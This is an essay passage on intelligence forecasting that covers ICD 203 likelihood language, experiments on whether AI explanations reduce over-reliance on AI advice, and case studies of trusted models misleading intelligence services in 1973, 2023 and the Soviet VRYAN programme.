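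This works only if people ask for the explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. An official who never opens the top-level reasons will not see what the short account leaves out.

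Clear reasons do not always persuade, either. In the mid-1990s Davis and a colleague applied the method to North Korea's new ruler, Kim Jong Il, while the United States was preparing its negotiating objectives. Davis recalls that their analysis struck people as interesting and provocative but was not persuasive enough.

The layout can also change the decision. In a 2003 paper in Kulick and Davis, Davis imagines a commander outside Baghdad who must choose between a deliberate attack and fast, deep thrusts into the city. A display that follows traditional doctrine shows only what happens if the enemy does its worst. It rates the deliberate attack "marginal" and the thrusts "very bad", so the commander chooses the deliberate attack. Davis then adds columns for the likely and best outcomes, without changing the assessment of the enemy. The thrusts now rate "marginal" in the likely case and "very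 good" in the best. An equal weighting of the three columns still favours the deliberate attack, but an aggressive commander might choose the thrusts, wisely or not.

### What Directive 203 requires

American analysts have rules about how to word a forecast. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), applies to analysis across the intelligence agencies, which must review their own work against it. The directive gives each expression of likelihood a range:

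| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the basis for the judgment is, including the sources, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst is not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried reader could take a phrase like "low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely.

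Analysts once used such language without explaining it. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example. A 2004 law required the agencies to check whether their products properly expressed uncertainty and confidence, and the 2007 version of the directive put this requirement into practice.

The directive also tells analysts to:

- describe the quality of their sources and methodologies;
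- keep evidence separate from assumptions and judgments;
- state any assumption on which the argument depends, and what follows if it is wrong;
- assess plausible alternatives;
- name indicators that would change the judgment.

It does not mention adversary models, but a model is a methodology, and most of the numbers in one are assumptions or judgments. A modelled explanation therefore needs a label that distinguishes it from evidence. In the strike example, the network gave a 2.5% chance of repression after a report that the leader had left the organisers alone. An analyst following the directive might write:

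> There is almost no chance that the leader will repress the strikers. Confidence in this judgment is low because it comes from a probability model that relies on experts' estimates. The model assumes that he would act against the strike's organisers before using force. If he might leave them free until the troops are ready, the risk is about five times as high, though repression is still very unlikely. Reports of troops moving towards the capital would raise the estimated risk.

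Without the phrase about five times the risk, the reader would see only a change from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely", which sounds minor.

The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of a methodology, but it does not explicitly require them to report how often its forecasts have been right. An analyst could therefore satisfy every rule in the list with a model whose accuracy nobody had ever measured.

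### Why detail persuades

Davis thought the results of his models could easily be told as stories. A story about an adversary might begin with the leader deciding that sanctions will ruin the economy by spring and concluding that his neighbour's ally will stay out of a war. He then wins over his generals, stages an incident at the border, and invades before the rains.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance and none affects the others. The chance that the whole story comes true is:

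0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

In the directive's vocabulary, a story with five steps, each at the top of the "likely" range, is "unlikely". If each step has a 70% chance, the story has a 17% chance and is "very unlikely".

The steps in a real story usually affect one another. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the four later steps has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 65% chance. But a story can never be more probable than its least probable step. The claim that the leader will invade is always at least as probable as a story about why and when he invades, because he might invade for other reasons or in another season.

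Readers find a forecast more convincing when it includes a story of how the event would happen. They check each step against what they know, find it plausible, and move on, and nothing prompts them to multiply the probabilities of the steps. The steps also explain one another, so the outcome no longer seems unexplained. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break than a separate group gave to a break alone. The two estimates can't both be right, because the first scenario includes the second.

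Some details make a claim more probable. Five independent reports that troops are loading ammunition each raise the odds of the same event, whereas the five steps in the story must all happen for the forecast to be right. The two kinds of detail can look alike in a well-written paragraph, but a reader can tell them apart by asking whether the forecast would still hold if one of the details were false.

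A language model can supply any number of plausible steps. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that such models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that their authoritative tone may lead analysts to give these hypotheses too much weight. The article is an argument rather than an experiment, but experimenters have tested parts of it.

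### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

A useful experiment measures how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. An explanation that helps people judge the advice should raise at least one of these rates without lowering the other. If the explanation only makes the advice more persuasive, people will follow more of the correct advice but reject less of the wrong advice.

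In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw written explanations, and some saw the separate verdicts that the AI had reached from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

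| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

The explanations led people to follow more of the good advice but did not help them spot the bad. The small drop in rejections could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, mainly because the advice was usually right and people followed more of it. Even the group that saw everything made the correct decision only 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI's advice.

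Showing the separate verdicts did make people significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice. Whether such a display helps overall depends on how good the adviser is:

change in accuracy = (4.9 × share of advice that is right) − (6.1 × share that is wrong)

With advice that is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by about 2.2 points. If people responded in the same way to advice that was right only 40% of the time, accuracy would fall by 1.7 points. The break-even point is about 55%, and an agency that has never scored its model cannot know whether its model is right more or less often than that.

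The separate verdicts changed people's behaviour mainly when they agreed with each other, and barely affected decisions when they conflicted. People treated agreement as confirmation, though the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Analysts could make the same mistake if two adversary models agree because the same experts supplied the numbers for both.

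### When the analyst knows something the model does not

An analyst often has a report that the model has not taken into account. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment on a similar situation, in which 752 online participants predicted whether a company would hire each of 40 candidates. For the first 20, participants and the AI both knew the candidate's education and experience. For the rest, participants also had a rating of personality, the most important of the three factors, and knew that the AI did not have it. They made each prediction before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

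| AI reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI despite knowing more | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People did use what they knew, and all three groups became much more accurate. But those who saw the AI's reasoning gained two or three points less, because they deferred to the AI more often. They did so even though they had committed to an answer of their own and knew exactly what the AI was missing, which should have protected them. An analyst may lack the second protection, since they may not know which reports a model includes.

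The brief reasoning was about as persuasive as the extensive reasoning. In this experiment, whether participants saw any reasons mattered more than how many they saw, so shortening a modelled explanation may not make it safer.

Other studies also found that giving people reasons did not make them much better at judging advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), roughly 200 people assessed claims with an AI system's help. One group saw explanations of its verdict, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw none. The groups did not differ detectably in over-reliance, though people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation works. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Among those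 new to AI who read text explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% switched when it was wrong.

Explanations can mislead experienced people too. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators screened early-stage innovations. Written reasons made the AI's recommendations more persuasive but did not make the decisions more accurate. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, apparently about the same experiment, reports that the reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, including ideas that an expert panel thought should go forward. The short account of an adversary's rejected options may carry a similar risk, since a fluent reason may persuade an analyst to stop watching for an option that the adversary is still considering.

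### Explanations that reduced over-reliance

Some explanations have helped. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people relied less on incorrect suggestions when they saw only part of the explanation and had to work out the rest. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People could check the answer for themselves in both tasks.

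*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations helped people notice that an AI was unreliable. In that research, misleading pictures also often persuaded people more than errors in text did, and people were more likely to question the AI when the picture and text conflicted. A neat influence diagram may therefore need more checking than a paragraph that makes the same claim. Mishra and colleagues cite another study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers.

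In all these results, the explanation helped when it gave people something to check, such as a missing step or a contradiction, rather than merely plausible reasons they couldn't test. This suggests that the most valuable part of a decision table is the row an analyst can compare with a past crisis.

The average results are still discouraging. Mishra and colleagues cite one meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that showing an explanation with the prediction did not improve it further. Another meta-analysis, of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

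### Automation bias and its opposite

Researchers use "automation bias" for over-reliance on an automated system and "algorithm aversion" for under-reliance on one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, which would include a bargaining model or a set of decision rules worked out on paper.

Logg, Minson and Moore found in several experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But in one experiment, professionals who worked on national security for the US government relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

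Algorithm aversion can be deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier rounds, where they could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the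 AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

This is good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead, but not that their training was the cause. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of public experience with AI. The cadets were also better at the task before they received any advice, scoring 77% during practice compared with the civilians' 52%, although the adjusted figures account for this.

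The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to count many agreements as rejections. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 trials for the cadets. The study counts 516, so it seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

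Telling cadets about the adviser's testing had a clearer effect. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to the civilians. The directive's requirement to describe the quality of a methodology may therefore be more useful to trained readers than to the general public.

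### Soldiers and intelligence professionals

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military study, tested explanations, which Kahn and colleagues did not do. It used a replica of an AI system for choosing targets in two experiments. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

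According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. The comparison between the AI and a human officer shows that explanations can reduce aversion to the AI, but participants who trust both equally are not necessarily better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. To learn whether explanations also improve judgment, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong and count how often participants rejected them.

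People may also ignore a system altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre observed participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and concluded that people may not always take the data from an AI decision aid into account, although most work in the field assumes they do.

The most encouraging result for explanations comes from *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a National Intelligence University monograph. Experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI gave them more explainable recommendations. They said they had relied on the advice more, but their decisions showed that they had not. If they did better without following the advice more often, they were probably choosing better when to follow it, which is what explanations are meant to help people do. They were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level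 they chose. Hood suggests that having the choice may matter more than the amount of explanation. This fits Davis's idea of showing reasons on request, provided that people do ask for them.

### How far the results carry over to analysts

None of these experiments gave an analyst a modelled explanation of a foreign leader and then checked the forecast. The closest experiments differ from intelligence work in ways that could bias the results in either direction.

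Most online participants spend a few minutes, for a small payment, on a subject they may never think about again, while analysts have years of knowledge, colleagues who read their drafts, and a career to protect. The results from the cadets and Hood's professionals suggest that people like analysts may be harder to mislead. Chen and colleagues think experts might trust their own knowledge more, but might also be more easily persuaded by reasoning in the authoritative jargon of their field. The results from the experienced evaluators show that expertise alone is not enough to prevent people from being misled.

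Analysts also have a harder task, because they can't check a foreign leader's intentions the way one can check a used car's market price or compare an aircraft's wings with a guide. If explanations help mainly when people can check them, they may help less with judging intent than with almost any task tested so far. An analyst who spent two days building the model may also be too attached to its explanation to check it, whereas participants in these experiments had no such stake in the advice.

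Larger studies of analysts would settle some of this, but analysts are hard to recruit. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), which tested whether training helped people tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, had 32 analysts. Mishra and colleagues calculated that 240 people were enough to reliably detect a difference in accuracy of 3.7 percentage points. With 32 analysts, the same design could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, and 10 points is more than three times the effect that explanations had on the people judging used cars. An agency that ran such a test and found no effect could not conclude that its explanations were harmless.

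## How trusted models have misled intelligence services

Few experiments on trust have involved analysts, so most of the evidence about over-reliance in intelligence comes from failures that governments later investigated. Two errors of reasoning appear in several of these failures, and Bayes' rule shows how much each can distort an analyst's conclusions.

### Explaining away and circular evidence

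An analyst starts with a 5% chance that a neighbour will attack this month, or odds of 1 to 19. Three independent indicators then appear, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, the odds become 64 to 19, and the probability of an attack rises to 77%.

A colleague trusts a model in which this neighbour does not want war, and finds a harmless reason for each indicator. The troops are on exercise, the reservists were due for training, and the diplomats' families have gone home for a holiday. The colleague therefore gives each indicator a ratio of 1.1, and the odds of war rise to only 1.33 to 19, a probability of 6.5%.

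Explaining evidence away can be correct, as it was when the swimmer's doctor confirmed an innocent cause for her positive steroid tests. The colleague has only thought of a possible exercise, without confirming it. Suppose troops mass at the border in 80% of the months before an attack and in 20% of quiet months, and that the massings in quiet months are all exercises. The ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%) already allows for exercises, so an analyst who lowers it to 1.1 because this is "probably an exercise" counts the harmless explanation twice. Proof that an exercise is under way would justify a lower ratio, unless an attacker would also hold one as cover.

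Circular evidence usually has the opposite effect. One indicator with a likelihood ratio of 4 gives a probability of 17%. If the same report reaches headquarters by two routes and the analyst counts it twice, the probability rises to 46%, and counting it five times would raise it to 98%.

An analyst can also mistake a model's own output for evidence that the model is right. The colleague who used the model to set the three ratios at 1.1 may see that the probability has hardly moved and conclude that the model has passed three tests. But the ratios came from the model, so they could not test it.

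### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. Israeli Military Intelligence, which produced the national estimate of the risk of war, had called the risk low the day before. Its judgment followed from what Israelis still call "the conception", which had two conditions:

- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, above all at the airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli Air Force;
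- Syria would not start a major war except together with Egypt.

The evidence for the first condition was good. Ashraf Marwan, an aide to President Anwar Sadat and the son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, was secretly working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. His material showed that Egyptian leaders thought a war would be hopeless without long-range bombers or missiles, and that Sadat was pressing Moscow for them. Forecasts based on the conception had also been correct. Sadat called 1971 the year of decision, but no war came. When new warnings arrived in the spring of 1973, the chief of staff raised the army's readiness. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, said war was unlikely, and no war followed that spring.

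But in October 1972 Sadat had told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the eastern bank, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect them. Egypt needed to destroy the Israeli Air Force only if it meant to reconquer all of Sinai, and Sadat now wanted only enough of a victory to restart diplomacy.

In the weeks before the attack, analysts had a separate explanation for each warning:

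| Warning | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| Egyptian troops and bridging equipment massed at the canal | A large autumn exercise |
| Syrian tanks and artillery massed near the Golan Heights | Fear of an Israeli attack, after Israel shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September |
| King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack | Syria would not fight without Egypt |
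| The Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both countries | A quarrel with Moscow, or Soviet fear of an Israeli strike |

The exercise was real, but it was also cover for the attack. A lieutenant in the army's Southern Command suggested this in two reports at the start of October, but his superior did not pass them on.

The second condition, that Syria would fight only alongside Egypt, should have made the Syrian build-up more alarming, because signs that Syria was about to fight were also signs that Egypt was. The analysts reasoned only from Egypt to Syria. They believed Egypt was not ready, so they concluded that the Syrian tanks could not mean war. A Bayesian network linking the two countries would have used evidence about either one to update the estimates for both.

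The assessment of 5 October is an unusually clear case of explaining away evidence. Israeli analysts acknowledged that the Egyptian army's positions on the canal looked offensive, but they judged war improbable because, as far as they could tell, Egypt's view of the military balance had not changed. That night Marwan told the head of Mossad that war would begin the next day. Israel started to mobilise its reserves in the morning, and the attack came at about two in the afternoon. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

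A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, published its first findings in April 1974. It found that Military Intelligence had received plenty of warnings in the last days before the war but misread them because it clung stubbornly to the conception. The commission thought the first condition might once have been correct, but it had become obsolete as Egypt acquired new weapons and political circumstances changed, and nobody had re-examined it. The commission also criticised Zeira for promising the army enough warning to call up its reserves. It found no grounds for such an absolute promise, on which the army had based its defence plans. It recommended removing Zeira and the chief of staff, and wanted other parts of the government to do their own research so that ministers would not depend on a single estimate.

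Analysts had mostly good information in 1973, and their model had described Egyptian thinking fairly well until late 1972. They failed mostly because they trusted the model too much. They kept treating a condition that Sadat had set for himself as a fixed fact about Egypt, and each quiet month made them more confident. The apparent false alarm that spring may have been correct, since Sadat later said that he had planned to attack in May and put it off. A postponed attack looks the same in the records as one that was never planned, so analysts learn to discount the signs that preceded it.

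### Israel before October 2023

Almost exactly fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people, according to DW. The attackers also took around 250 hostages. Israel's military had come to believe that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm and economic benefits to another war. From 2018 to 2021 the government had offered Hamas Qatari money, larger fishing zones and entry permits for merchants in exchange for restraint. The military's own inquiry, summarised by Ynet, describes a belief that Hamas was a secondary threat and that Military Intelligence "knew everything".

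According to findings that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, published in March 2025, the agency received a Hamas plan for a mass raid in 2018 and again in 2022 (Israel Hayom, *Failure in handling intelligence*, 2025). Israelis called the plan "Jericho Wall". The agency did not consider it a realistic threat (Michigan Public, 2025) and never turned it into a scenario for which Israel should prepare. When weak signs appeared in the summer of 2023, there was therefore no hypothesis for them to support, just as evidence cannot support an option left out of a Bayesian network.

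The clearest warning was a technical one, the activation of about 45 Hamas communication devices by 5 October. Hamas had activated 38 during the Jewish holidays in 2022 and 37 during Ramadan in 2023, and had not attacked either time. An analyst who knew of those two cases would reasonably conclude that activation often means nothing. Israel learned only later that Hamas had considered attacking on both occasions. The signal had therefore been a better guide to Hamas's intentions than its record suggested, and analysts had mistaken two near misses for false alarms, as analysts may also have done in May 1973.

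At about one in the morning on 7 October, the Shin Bet wrote in a summary that a series of worrying signs pointed to preparations for an attack, but that other signs suggested routine and Hamas had recently agreed to an understanding with Israel. The agency concluded that Hamas was not interested in escalation. Two hours later it warned the army and police of possible offensive action, without giving its likely size or timing. At 4:30 its director and senior staff discussed a local raid or a kidnapping and sent a small special unit south. Some officials also feared a miscalculation, since Hamas might only be bracing for an Israeli strike. Analysts had explained the Syrian tanks in a similar way, but this time the explanation was partly true, because Hamas did expect a strike after the holidays.

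The two Israeli failures have a good deal in common, but they differ in ways that matter for how a service should use a model:

| | 1973 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted assumption | Egypt would wait for bombers, and Syria for Egypt | Hamas wanted calm and could not invade in force |
| Visible preparations | Two armies on the borders | Mostly weak signs, including the activated devices |
| Human sources | An agent close to Sadat, who warned of war the night before | Few in Gaza |
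| Assessments | One service produced the national estimate | The Shin Bet and the military differed over deterrence |

Missing information contributed more to the failure in 2023 than in 1973. The Shin Bet had trouble recruiting informants in Gaza, and the officials who met that night did not have the attack plan in front of them. The agency and Military Intelligence left out two abnormal indicators when they combined their information. The model was also worse, because the 1973 conception had once described Egyptian policy correctly, whereas the view of Hamas may have been wrong for years.

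The last row of the table is a problem for the Agranat Commission's remedy, because a rival view is of little use if nobody is responsible for acting on it. The Shin Bet insists that it never judged Hamas to be deterred, so Israel did have a second opinion in 2023. L'Orient Today's *Israeli Shin Bet acknowledges failure in preventing Oct 7 attack* reports that a month before the attack the agency had noted an "unstable period" and recommended killing senior Hamas leaders in Gaza. Yet when its officers had to interpret the signals on the night of the attack, they reached much the same conclusion as they would have using the military's model. The agency also thought that its job was to warn of terrorist attacks and that the military's was to warn of war.

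Trust in the border defences made the mistake more damaging. According to Ynet, the military stationed fewer troops behind the barrier because it was confident in it. If officials expected the barrier to hold whatever Hamas wanted, they had less reason to worry about misjudging Hamas. In 1973 the army had similarly relied on Zeira's promise of a warning.

These findings come from the organisations that failed. The Shin Bet's published report was only eight pages long and also blamed government policy for the growth of Hamas, according to Ynet. Sources close to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said it did not reflect the scale of the agency's negligence. The Shin Bet found that it had not underestimated the enemy, but the military's inquiry found that the army had grossly underestimated Hamas's capabilities (Sasipornkarn, 2025). A panel of experts led by the retired general Sami Turgeman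 later reviewed the military's failures. In November 2025 the panel named six main causes, including a severe failure to perceive the reality of Gaza and Hamas and a lack of engagement with the Jericho Wall plan (Israel Today, 2025). The accounts agree that the plan was neglected, and that agreement is stronger evidence than any agency's view of its own attitude to deterrence.

### A computer that scored Soviet strength

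The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, put much of its model of the United States into a computer program. The fullest public account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American report declassified in 2015. The report calls the program VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a tool, and began running it in 1979.

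VRYAN held 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. It gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and expressed Soviet strength on the same scale:

| Soviet score | Reported meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

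If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report repeats a claim, from a redacted source, that Moscow would then launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks. But the board found no sign that the military had tied any operational plan to the score.

Because the American score was fixed, the Soviet score could fall without any Soviet decline. If the Soviet Union starts at 60 and American strength then grows by a third while Soviet strength stays the same, the Soviet score falls to 60 ÷ 1.33 = 45. A fall from "safe" to nearly "critical" might therefore reflect only American economic growth and new weapons.

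The more serious fault was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. This led them to treat a score that measured capability as a sign of intent. The published description of VRYAN includes nothing to represent what an American president would want or fear from a nuclear war. Simulations that American intelligence later ran to approximate VRYAN suggest that this omission was important. Citing them, the board estimated that after a massive surprise attack, Soviet forces could still have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. That was a disaster for Soviet planners, but an American president who struck first could still expect about 1,500 nuclear warheads in return.

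The model reportedly used the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War, when industrial output and manpower wore an enemy down over years. Those factors are a poor guide to a war that might be over in an hour. The score may have been roughly right in showing that the Soviet Union was falling behind, but that was not evidence of an American attack.

### The search for indicators

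From 1981 the KGB also had its officers abroad report signs of an attack. Historians usually call this effort Operation RYAN, though the 1990 report uses VRYAN for both the computer model and the officers' reporting. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists hundreds of things to watch for, including a large number of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials suddenly leaving a ball at the same time. Some, such as the movement of nuclear weapons to aircraft, would be alarming in any circumstances, but others would also occur during a budget crisis or a state funeral.

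East German files on the operation, introduced in Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, record 292 indicators by 1986. The KGB and its East German partner, the Stasi, do not seem to have ranked or weighted them. An invented example shows the danger. Suppose each indicator appears in 5% of ordinary weeks and in 10% of the weeks before an attack, and that all are independent. About 15 of them will appear in an ordinary week by chance. Each doubles the odds of an attack, so those 15 together multiply the odds by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.

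The 277 indicators that did not appear are evidence too. Each absence multiplies the odds by only 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947, but together the 277 absences more than cancel the alarming reports and leave the odds about a hundred times lower than they started. Real indicators overlap, so both figures would be less extreme in practice, but the direction would be the same. A headquarters that counts only the indicators that appear will therefore find an ordinary week alarming.

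From February 1983 Moscow required the KGB's offices abroad to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The London office often failed to send these reports but did send alarming ones, although its political officers did not believe that an attack was coming. In March 1984 it took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a top-priority message "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. When the office reported a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on Moscow's list of warning signs, headquarters singled out the report for praise.

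KGB reports from abroad did not normally identify their sources, so Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from secret intelligence. If Soviet military intelligence sent the same story, headquarters could count it twice. Officers also had an incentive to report warning signs, because finding a blood drive pleased their superiors and reporting that the blood banks were quiet gained them nothing. As Moscow became more alarmed, it asked for more warnings, and the number it received came to reflect its own demand.

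*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that the KGB's Lev Shapkin warned against being deceived by the large number of measures and indicators. Shapkin also observed that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness. An attack from those forces might not produce many of the listed signs, so the absence of those signs was less reassuring than it looked. The point is sensible, but accepting it meant discounting most of the evidence that could have reassured Moscow.

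Errors about weapons also made the American threat look greater than it was. Warsaw Pact sources gave the Pershing II missile a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow.

### How far Soviet leaders relied on it

The board concluded in 1990 that key Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike. It focused mainly on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. During the exercise, some Soviet air units stopped routine flights, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter and went on 30-minute alert. The board thought commanders might have suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack, but it found it hard to judge how worried they were. American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation.

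The board was more cautious about the computer model, and wrote that the extent to which VRYAN drove Politburo thinking "is not clear". It suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. That would be automation bias at the highest level, but the report gives no example of a leader who changed a decision because of the model's score.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that the near-war is a myth. He finds that RYAN, the Soviet warning system, was still a research project when Able Archer took place. A month earlier, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, had told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. The evidence linking RYAN to fear of the exercise comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer and British agent,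 who later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the system seriously. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds the case persuasive and cautions that American documents can show what Americans thought Soviet leaders believed, which may differ from what those leaders actually believed.

Soviet leaders' private statements mostly support Miles. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and soon to lead the country, told the Stasi's chief that Washington was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to win without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that their allies would oppose a first strike. But Andropov had also told a KGB conference in 1981 that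 the new American administration was actively preparing for nuclear war, and the agency had reorganised its priorities accordingly.

Miles's argument also has gaps. The KGB's own archives remain closed, and most of his evidence that RYAN was immature concerns the list of indicators and the plans for analysing them by computer. It does not directly refute the report that a computer had been scoring the balance of power since 1979. An unfinished system can still send alarming messages, and London was receiving instructions by February 1983.

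The East German files complicate both accounts. Gordievsky said interest in RYAN faded in 1984, and the board accepted this. But Wolf's note shows the KGB creating a new division for RYAN that July and setting aside 300 posts. Jones, in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, infers from Shapkin's warning about deception that the KGB feared a false alarm could lead to a Soviet first strike. This is a guess, because the note mentions neither Able Archer nor a Soviet first strike. Fischer, a retired CIA officer writing in the same collection, thinks the Soviets were nervous "but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

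Soviet leaders clearly feared American superiority. There is much weaker evidence that they expected an imminent attack, and almost none that VRYAN's score of 45 brought them closer to war. VRYAN rested on a bad premise and even worse reports from abroad, but the leaders may have trusted it less than its reputation suggests, in which case their doubts were a safeguard against its errors.

### Failures leave more records than successes

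Suppose a service holds a model in which an adversary does not want war, and dismisses 100 alarms because of it. An attack follows five of them, and each attack leads to an inquiry that finds clear warnings, a trusted model and analysts who explained the warnings away. The other 95 alarms had the same warnings, model and analysts, but nobody investigates them because no attack followed. Anyone who reads only the five inquiries will conclude that dismissing warnings leads to disaster, even though the service was right to dismiss 95 of the 100 alarms.

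The policy can be unwise even though it is right so often. Acting on every alarm would mean 95 unnecessary mobilisations to avoid five surprises, or 19 for each surprise avoided. That is worth doing if a surprise does more than 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary mobilisation. An inquiry that studies only the surprises leaves out the false alarms, so it cannot show whether analysts should have reacted differently to the same evidence.

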